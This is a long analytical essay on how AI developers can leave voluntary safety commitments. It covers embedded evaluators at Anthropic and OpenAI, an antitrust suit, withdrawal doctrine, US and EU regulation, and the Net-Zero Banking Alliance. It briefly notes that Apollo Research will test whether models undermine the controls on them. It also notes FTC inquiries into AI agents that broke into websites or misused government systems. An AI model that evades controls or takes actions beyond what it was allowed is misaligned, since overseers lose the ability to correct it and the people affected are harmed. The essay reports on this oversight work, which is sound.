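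Anthropic and OpenAI then negotiated with the evaluators. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says both companies had sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices.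 It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

That is close to what Amodei promised, though with some reservations. A model's architecture can matter to its risks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic restricts access to architecture details because evaluators may also work for other developers, but that it will generally try to share them when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on narrower questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

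OpenAI's version followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

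The evaluators' access is much narrower than an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo Research's access is somewhat broader, but *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for a four-month pilot.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
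|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people; no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Material | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Staff | May speak to evaluators as to a colleague | OpenAI approves contacts in advance; evaluators may ask for others | Researchers whom OpenAI provides for context |
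| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may criticise | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI; redactions of non-public information |

Critics focused on what the assessors would be unable to find out. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of assessors' teams and sets different terms for each organisation. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company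 is suing OpenAI, but the terms it describes largely agree with the assessors' own accounts.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. He also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired considered the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. During his last week at OpenAI, one of them, Mikita Balesni, watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

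OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The assessors also have some protection against being used for show. Transluce is taking no payment and will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation.

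These assessments are useful, but they fall short of what Altman promised. A new programme may reasonably start small, and he set no date, promising only more news soon, so in November it was too early to call OpenAI's pledge broken. If the pilots end in the spring and nothing broader replaces them, that excuse will no longer apply.

It is also unclear which promise OpenAI thinks it is keeping. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments "support our commitments under the White House Accord". Zvi noticed that the announcement did not mention the pledge of 12 September. The Accord calls for an independent outside assessment of safety controls, which the pilots may well provide, but it does not specify how much access the assessors must have. In this way, a company could replace a demanding promise with an easier one without announcing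 that it had dropped the first.

Under the conduct rule, OpenAI could argue that it left the September pledge when it signed the narrower agreements, and that Balesni's question no longer applies. Under either of the other rules, it still owes employee-like access. That result better fits what both sides have said, since OpenAI has not disowned the pledge and its critics are asking it to do more.

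### The antitrust suit of 18 September 2026

Six days after Altman's reply, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for Northern California. They argue that the developers' public statements had already created an unlawful commitment among them. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down AI development, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The case is a proposed class action, so the four need the court's permission to represent other subscribers across the country.

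The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They accept that AI may need to slow down for safety. They do not object if each company decides this for itself, or if the companies ask the government for rules or an antitrust exemption.

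ETV Bharat reported that the companies had not responded to the allegations by 19 September. One likely defence is that they expressed opinions but made no agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade but lets companies make the same choice independently. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors alone is not enough.

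Competitors can make an agreement without signing anything, however, and they can do so in stages. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors letters that each named all eight, asking them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors complied, at least in part, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each knew that the plan required the others to take part. The plaintiffs could compare Amodei's essay, which asked for cooperation among developers, to those letters.

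The comparison is weaker on what happened next, because the distributors changed their terms, whereas no endorsement on 12 September specified a slower schedule. Altman definitely promised to let evaluators in, but that does not slow a company down. He also wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks, which suggests that the company had reached its view before Amodei published.

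Courts have been cautious about treating public remarks as agreements. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investors that his airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would rather follow Delta than lead. Delta announced such a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, but in 2017 a federal judge ruled for the airlines because the evidence was consistent with Delta deciding independently. The AI developers' statements were at least as public, and vaguer about what anyone would do.

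If the plaintiffs proved an agreement on pace, good intentions might not make it lawful. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue similarly that competitors may not decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous". Amodei had seen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman answered, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence. A company can admit evaluators on its own without an exemption,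 but it is much less clear that companies could agree to slow down together without one.

The suit also gives the companies a reason to be careful about how they describe their commitments. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had committed to evaluators "voluntarily and unilaterally", and he used similar words for its later steps. This description is accurate and would help in an antitrust case, but it also weakens any claim that rivals could make on Anthropic as partners, since a company that acted alone needs nobody's consent to stop. A company that defends a safety pledge as a set of independent decisions would also find it hard to argue later that a rival was not free to leave.

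### How a company leaves an agreement among competitors

A company that joined an unlawful agreement may need to prove when it left. Each participant can be liable for harm that the whole group causes, so leaving early can save a company a great deal of money. It may also mean that the deadline for suing the company has passed.

The leading case is United States v. United States Gypsum (1978), in which the government prosecuted plasterboard makers for fixing prices. The trial judge told the jury that a company could withdraw only by notifying every other member of the conspiracy or by reporting it to the authorities. The Supreme Court held that this instruction was too narrow, because a company may also withdraw through affirmative acts that are inconsistent with the conspiracy's aim and communicated in a way reasonably likely to reach the others. A manufacturer that openly started a price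 war might satisfy this test without notifying anyone directly.

In Smith v. United States (2013), a criminal case about drug dealing in Washington, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a defendant who claims to have withdrawn from a conspiracy has to prove it. Calvin Smith had spent the last six years of the conspiracy in prison for another crime, and he argued that the government should have to show that he had not left. The Court disagreed, and held that merely taking no further part is not enough to withdraw. It reasoned partly that Smith would know what he had done to leave, while the government could hardly prove that he had never done anything to leave.

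This is close to the combined rule, except that conspicuous conduct can replace an announcement. Applied to the four cases, it would keep in the agreement both the company that never complied and the one that silently stopped complying. The company that rewrote its policy and claimed continuity would also stay in, since it told the others the opposite of what it would need to prove. The status of the company that announced its exit but kept complying would be uncertain, because a court might ask what it had done that was inconsistent with the agreement's aim.

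The rule that a party claiming to have withdrawn must prove it also suits safety commitments, because a developer knows when it dismissed its auditor and whom it told. Outsiders have little more than its public documents, and as the 2023 scores show, missing documents prove little either way. If a company claims to have left before it released a dangerous model, it should be able to produce a dated notice.

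The demand for inconsistent acts is poorly suited to safety commitments. The law has good reason to want a member leaving a price-fixing agreement to act against the agreement's aim, because that aim is harmful. But a safety commitment aims to protect people, so a rule that recognised an exit only after the company had dropped its safeguards would reward it for doing what everyone else hopes it will not do. Calder, for instance, should be able to end its agreement with Arden and Brook and still hold back a model it considers dangerous.

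A developer could face both standards at once. If Google wanted to show that it had never joined, or had left, any agreement to slow down, it could state publicly that it sets its own pace, and then do so. It could keep the auditor it promised under the Accord, because the suit concerns the pace of development, not audits.

### Which rule to use

For voluntary safety commitments, the announcement rule is the best of the three, as long as the announcement is public, names the commitment and reaches the other signatories. Vague hints should not count, just as an employer must be unequivocal when it leaves joint bargaining. A company that claims to have left should have to prove it.

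Rivals gain the most from a rule that a company must announce its exit, because they get a warning while they can still respond. They also lose little by treating a silent company as a party. If they discover that it has stopped complying, they can respond to the breach without first deciding whether it has left, for instance by suspending any restraint they exercised for its benefit. Under the conduct rule, they would have to notice an unannounced exit and guess its date.

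The announcement rule discourages bluffing more than the combined rule does, though a rival might still prefer the combined rule because an announcement can be a bluff. A company could declare that it was leaving, keep complying, and hope that the others would offer it easier terms to stay. Under the announcement rule, it would give up its claims on the others as soon as its exit took effect, whereas the combined rule would let it keep those claims until it changed its behaviour, so it would risk less by threatening to leave.

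A regulator or auditor needs to know the date a company left, because the company is responsible for what it owed up to then. A dated statement of withdrawal provides this, but compliance often declines gradually. An evaluator might lose access to one system in January, a second in March and the building in May, and reasonable people could date the exit to any of these. Recording each as a breach avoids this problem, because each has its own date.

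The public's interest is more mixed. Under the announcement rule, companies stay on the list of signatories long after they stop keeping the commitments, or even if they never started, as with some of the companies that missed the Seoul deadline. A hospital that picked a supplier from that list could be badly misled. The conduct rule would make the list more accurate if someone could see enough of what companies do to maintain it, but at present nobody can. Removing a company from the list would also remove the public's grounds for complaint.

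The rule's main weakness is that a company that expects criticism for leaving will be tempted to stay silent. It will remain bound, but that matters only if someone finds out that it has stopped complying. An evaluator with an employee's access would probably notice within days that the company had removed a safeguard, but one with six weeks, a list of approved contacts and no right to publish results on internal models might miss the change.

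## What leaving costs and how others respond

No law forbids a company from leaving the White House Accord. But several laws penalize companies that mislead customers, regulators or investors, and a company that stops complying while its name stays on a pledge may break one of them. Staff, customers, governments and rivals can also respond in ways that hurt a company that leaves, though the harm has often been small.

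### Deceptive promises under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. Under that test, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something likely to affect what that customer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

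A company cannot defend itself by saying that it was free not to make the promise. In January 2014, twelve companies settled FTC charges that they had claimed to take part in Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for protecting Europeans' personal data, after letting their certifications lapse. Any of them could lawfully have left the programme and deleted the claim. A signatory of the Accord that dismissed its auditor but kept advertising its participation would be in much the same position.

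A company may usually change its promises for the future if it does so openly. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information. It rented the information out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC charged that breaking the old policy was deceptive, and that applying the new one to information collected earlier was unfair. The settlement left Gateway free to offer new terms to new customers. Similarly, an AI developer could tell new customers that it no longer has an outside auditor. A hospital that had signed a two-year contract because of the audits would have a stronger complaint if they stopped halfway through, and the developer would be wise to let it cancel.

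The FTC would find the Accord difficult to use. Its statements about what "should" happen are hardly claims about any product, although its closing sentence comes closer. The FTC would also have to show that the audits mattered to customers. That is plausible for the hospital but much less so for someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays.

The FTC's usual remedy is an order to stop, which typically lasts 20 years and may require regular outside assessments. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, but the agency usually cannot obtain them for a first deceptive statement. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's quickest way to get refunds for consumers. Companies face large penalties when they violate an existing order. Facebook agreed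 to pay $5 billion in such a case in 2019.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC is already investigating two of the Accord's signatories. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that on 30 September 2026, the day after the signing, the agency confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that it had opened that summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC is also investigating METR, the evaluator that now works inside Anthropic.

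On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered records of security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

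The reported demands concern incidents in which AI agents broke into websites or misused government systems, not the companies' joint pledges. But the FTC, unlike outside researchers, can compare what a company told the public about its safeguards with its internal records. For example, it could use a civil investigative demand to find out whether OpenAI kept its 2023 promise to provide computing power for safety research.

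However, the FTC's independence is in doubt. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, which gave the White House more control over the agency, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, a translated Reuters report. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's AI task force. An administration that sponsored the Accord might punish a signatory that embarrassed it by leaving, or overlook a quiet failure to comply by a company it likes.

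State governments can act without the FTC under their own consumer-protection laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. Katz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* that they want tougher safeguards. According to Curi, the states claim OpenAI misled users, including children, about how safe the chatbot was. The suit does not depend on any joint pledge, but a state could use the same kind of law against a developer that falsely advertised outside audits.

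### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes a developer's own safety framework enforceable. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earn over $500 million a year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and makes sure its staff follow the framework.

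The law largely leaves the content of a safety framework to the developer. It does not set a threshold at which a company must stop, or require a particular kind of audit. A company must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to give notice beforehand, so it could raise a threshold, release a model under the new rule the same day and explain the change four weeks later. No official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

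A developer's stated reasons for leaving must be honest. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a company is following its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. For a company with that much revenue, the penalty matters mainly because it comes with a finding that the company broke the law.

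A developer that drafts its safety framework loosely gains some protection from complaints that it has violated the framework. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required the safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods.

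A developer can also keep a promise out of its framework. Anthropic publishes a compliance framework for SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. In February, when it removed the pause pledge from that policy, the statutory duty to give reasons applied only if the compliance framework contained the same promise. Anthropic explained the change anyway. Similarly, this part of the law requires a signatory to explain publicly why it dismissed the Accord's outside auditor if its SB 53 framework includes the auditor, but not if it mentioned the auditor only in a blog post.

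New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers much the same companies as California's law and also requires them to publish frameworks. The main differences are that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and that developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

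President Trump opposes both laws. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation, according to *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court or Congress could override one. If that happened, developers could weaken their frameworks without giving reasons, unless they still felt bound by the Seoul commitments, which also require them to explain such changes.

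### Leaving the European Code of Practice

A signatory that left the EU's Code of Practice would keep all its duties under the AI Act but lose the simplest way of showing that it meets them. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

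Both articles let a company rely on an approved code for now. A company outside the Code must show the European Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its measures with the Code's, and warned that the company might receive more requests for information. Leaving therefore mostly means extra paperwork and less trust from the regulator. Article 56 only allows the AI Office to invite companies to join a code, so leaving is not itself an offence.

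The cost is much higher for a company that leaves in order to do less. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.24 billion, would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission must also consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine, so a company that had left would lose a possible reason for leniency.

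### What a listed company risks

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which gave many new investors a reason to read its safety statements closely. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company were already listed, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had gone public in June. At least five of the Accord's six signatories therefore have public shareholders.

Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and they lost money as a result. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 sets a stricter rule for the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Buyers need not prove that the company knew a statement in it was false.

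Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. Suppose its registration statement had seriously misdescribed a safeguard, and the shares had fallen to $60 by the time investors sued. They would have lost $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that part of the fall had other causes, and each buyer would have to trace their shares to the offering. Even a small fraction of that sum would be far more than a penalty under California law.

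Companies have paid to settle claims that they misled investors about safety. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's claims about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the first of two fatal crashes.

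Vaguer statements are much safer for a company. In 2017, Hewlett-Packard's investors argued that the company had promoted its ethics code while its chief executive was violating it. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected their claim because it considered the code aspirational. A developer that calls itself "committed to safety" would probably be protected too. But if it falsely told investors that outside evaluators had access to its internal systems, documents could disprove that specific claim.

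Securities law does not stop a company from leaving a pledge. If its earlier statements were true when it made them, shareholders who dislike the decision can sell but have little to sue over. At Anthropic they also cannot overrule the decision, because the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. The same structure prevents impatient investors from voting to drop a safety commitment, though they can still put pressure on the company through the share price.

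### Staff, customers, governments and rivals

Employee pressure has more often led AI developers to make commitments than stopped them from withdrawing. In 2018, thousands of Google staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. When it removed that rule in February 2025, some employees objected publicly, but Google did not restore it.

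Anthropic's staff may have more influence, since the company recruits people partly on its reputation for safety. Its listing could strengthen their position, because employees who have sold some of their shares can better afford to resign over a broken promise. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, and that most restrictions on existing holders last up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027.

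Customers show little sign of punishing developers for dropping safety pledges. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, and its revenue in the third quarter was 47% higher than in the second. Customers may have bought more because the models improved, and some may have accepted Anthropic's reasons. But if the change had seriously damaged their trust, sales would probably have reflected it.

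Governments can reward or punish a company for leaving. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In that dispute the government penalized a company for keeping safety restrictions. The Accord is different because the president signed it himself, so a company that left this winter would risk offending him. Congress may also take an interest. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers and their subpoena powers from 3 January 2027, and their plans include inquiries into Google's AI features in schools and the smuggling of Nvidia's chips. Google and Nvidia, both signatories, therefore already have reason to avoid further attention.

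When a developer withdraws, its rivals can respond most directly, by withdrawing too. They could also stay and advertise that they still keep the commitment, which might win customers for a company that sells to hospitals or banks. The future of a joint commitment depends most on which they choose. A group of banks recently had to make the same choice.

### The collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

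Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with the support of the United Nations. Members promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, to set interim targets for 2030, and to report on their progress every year. Like the Accord's signatories, each bank made the same promise about its own conduct. Membership grew to more than 140 banks before members began leaving in large numbers.

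| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nineteen state attorneys general demand documents about the alliance from the six largest US banks |
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves |
| 20–31 December 2024 | Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| 2–7 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave |
| January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks leave |
| March 2025 | Japan's three largest banks leave |
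| April 2025 | Remaining members vote to loosen the terms |
| July–August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August 2025 | The alliance suspends its work and asks members to vote on its future |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance closes |

Republican politicians had pressed the American banks for more than two years, arguing that they were conspiring to deny credit to oil, gas and coal companies. A committee of the House of Representatives called the wider movement a "climate cartel", and Texas threatened to exclude alliance members from state business. In November 2024, Donald Trump won the presidential election, and eleven states sued three large investment managers on antitrust grounds over similar climate commitments. The banks were not defendants, and no court had found their alliance unlawful, but they could see that they might be sued next.

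The six American banks left within 32 days. Imitation may explain part of that speed, but all six faced the same threat and the same upcoming change of government, so they might have left that winter anyway. The later departures are better evidence that exits spread. Barclays explained its exit in August 2025 by saying that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans.

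Leaving was also easy to present as a minor change. The banks did not have to give notice, and most said they would pursue their climate goals on their own. Some soon scaled back those goals. Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 target within about ten weeks of leaving. Membership may have changed little anyway. The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut their lending to polluting industries any more than other banks had. If so, a bank that left lost a label and avoided some political trouble, but little changed for its borrowers.

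In April 2025 the remaining members tried to save the alliance by dropping the requirement to align their business with 1.5°C and accepting the looser range in the Paris Agreement, "well below" 2°C. Triodos, a Dutch bank that wanted the stricter rule, left in response. The change also failed to keep HSBC, Barclays and UBS, because most of the burden of membership for the largest banks was political.

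### Whether exits would spread among the AI signatories

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a group's behaviour can depend on a single member. In his model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others, called that person's threshold, have joined. The same model applies to companies leaving a pledge. Suppose six signatories have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first company leaves on its own, the second leaves because one has gone, and so on until nobody remains. In another group, identical except that the second company's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first company leaves. Outsiders who saw just one exit would think this group far more loyal to the pledge, although only one company's threshold is different.

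These thresholds are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but several features of the Accord would probably lower them. It has only six members, so one departure removes a sixth of the group, and each company can easily see what the others do. All six are American and answer to the same president. When political pressure drove out the American banks, European banks kept the alliance going for months, but the Accord has no members outside the United States that could do the same.

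The administration's pressure is weaker so far and instead supports the Accord, for which it set deadlines in December. That support depends heavily on President Trump. If he lost interest, or came to see the audits as an obstacle in a race with China, all six companies would know at once.

The Accord's main duties also carry less antitrust risk. Critics accused the banks of jointly denying credit to an industry, which would restrict output, whereas hiring an auditor does not. A signatory worried by the subscribers' antitrust suit could skip the regular meetings and still keep all four layers of controls and audits.

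AI developers also lose less business by being audited than the banks would have lost by keeping their promise. A bank that really stopped lending to oil companies would lose those clients to competitors, whereas an AI developer can be audited and still sell everything it makes. Developers would be much more tempted to leave a joint promise to delay a model, because each exit would make waiting more expensive for those that stayed. This suggests that the Accord's members are more likely to neglect their duties than to leave in a rush, and that an agreement on pace would collapse more like the banks' alliance did.

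### Free exit or cautious promises

Critics often argue that developers can leave voluntary pledges without consequence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Amodei's proposals can be revised whenever they get in Anthropic's way. He pointed out that supervisors work inside banks only because governments require it, and argued that without such compulsion, industry captures its monitors. He also quoted another critic's objection that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

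The evidence largely supports him on open departures. Google's weapons rule, Anthropic's promise to pause and the banks' climate targets all ended without a fine, and at least Anthropic's sales kept growing. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) likewise compared six AI governance arrangements and judged voluntary laboratory commitments to have the weakest institutional design. Rost's test of accountability requires that outsiders can see what a company does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. SB 53 partly gives outsiders the first two powers, but its penalties are too small to deter a company of Anthropic's size.

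Karpf's argument is weaker on secret departures. A company that removes its evaluators can expect them to say so, at least where it has no veto over what they publish. If it then claims that they are still there, it risks an FTC order, a California penalty and a shareholder suit, none of which it would face for admitting the truth. The law therefore gives the company a reason to admit the removal, provided that someone can discover the lie.

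Others worry that liability makes companies promise less. Nike's experience gives some support for this. In the 1990s it publicly defended conditions in its suppliers' factories, and the activist Marc Kasky sued it under California's false advertising laws. The state's Supreme Court held in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection. Nike then withheld its corporate responsibility report from the public. It settled the case in 2003 for $1.5 million, without any court deciding whether its statements were false, and did not publish another report until 2005.

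AI developers could respond in the same way, although SB 53 requires the largest to publish something. They can still write "we aim to" instead of "we will". The Accord's "should" may be an example of this softer wording, but its drafting history is not public. Investors' lawsuits also encourage softer wording, because courts are less likely to hold a company liable for an unmet aspiration than for a false statement of fact.

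Whether liability deters companies from signing depends on what triggers it. Suppose a company expects a pledge to bring it $50 million in trust and easier recruitment, and sees a 20% chance that it will have to leave. If every exit cost $500 million, the expected cost would be $100 million, more than the benefit, and the company would not sign. If only a concealed exit cost that much, a company that planned to be open about leaving could sign without expecting to pay it. American law is fairly close to the second rule, because a company that openly drops a pledge is rarely liable for not following it afterward.

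Nike's experience shows why even that rule can discourage promises. An honest company may worry that a court will mistake an error for a lie, or that it will pay for years of litigation before a court rules. SB 53 reduces the first worry by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith, and the second by leaving enforcement to the attorney general. Neither protection applies to section 11 claims, so a newly listed developer has good reason to keep uncertain safety promises out of its registration statement, even if it would make them elsewhere.

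## How an exit clause could be written

AI developers wrote almost nothing about withdrawal in their joint commitments, so a company that wants to leave has to argue from treaties, labour law and the ordinary meaning of a promise. The developers could avoid most of that argument by adding a one-page exit clause. Governments have long written such clauses into treaties, and researchers have studied how often states use them and which designs work.

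### How often states leave treaties

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. States joined such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, or about 21 times for every exit. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a member. Helfer infers from the large number of exits that a few treaties turned out badly for many of their members, who then left as a group. Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member, and 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the war had done so.

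These figures include some routine withdrawals. For example, a state that ratifies a revised labour convention may automatically leave the old one. The figures omit threats to leave, which sometimes work. The United States once gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention, which governs airlines' liability to passengers, and withdrew the notice after it got the changes it wanted.

Helfer describes a trade-off in drafting an exit clause. If leaving is easy, more governments will join and they may accept stricter duties. But once the treaty is in force, each member has less reason to spend money on complying, because the others might leave. If leaving is too hard, some governments refuse to join, and others stay and break the rules. A long notice period may ease the problem. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that such a period protects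 members against sudden opportunism by the others while still assuring them that they can eventually leave.

Many treaties combine several kinds of flexibility. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements and found that 70% had a withdrawal clause and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a party temporarily suspend a duty without leaving. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons lasted 15 years, could continue for another five if both sides agreed, and allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice because of extraordinary events.

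*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed START and several other arms-control and environmental treaties as possible models for AI. None of these treaties had a term ending it once it had achieved its purpose. A pact among AI developers would need such a term more than most treaties do, because a company that agrees to wait for better safeguards will want to know when it may stop waiting.

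### The price of suspending a duty

An escape clause is useful only if using it carries a penalty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two governments that have agreed to keep tariffs low but cannot predict how hard their own industries will press for protection. Without an escape clause, a year of strong pressure can push one government into breaking the agreement, and the other then retaliates permanently. With an escape clause, the government raises its tariff temporarily, accepts a penalty both sides agreed beforehand, and returns to the agreement with its reputation intact.

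A developer would face a similar choice. Suppose its cost of complying with a duty varies from quarter to quarter, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and suspending the duty for a quarter costs 7. The developer complies when compliance costs less than 7 and otherwise suspends the duty, which happens in 30% of quarters. Suppose also that leaving permanently would cost it 8, mostly because it would lose the benefit of its rivals' restraint. It then never leaves, because suspending always costs less.

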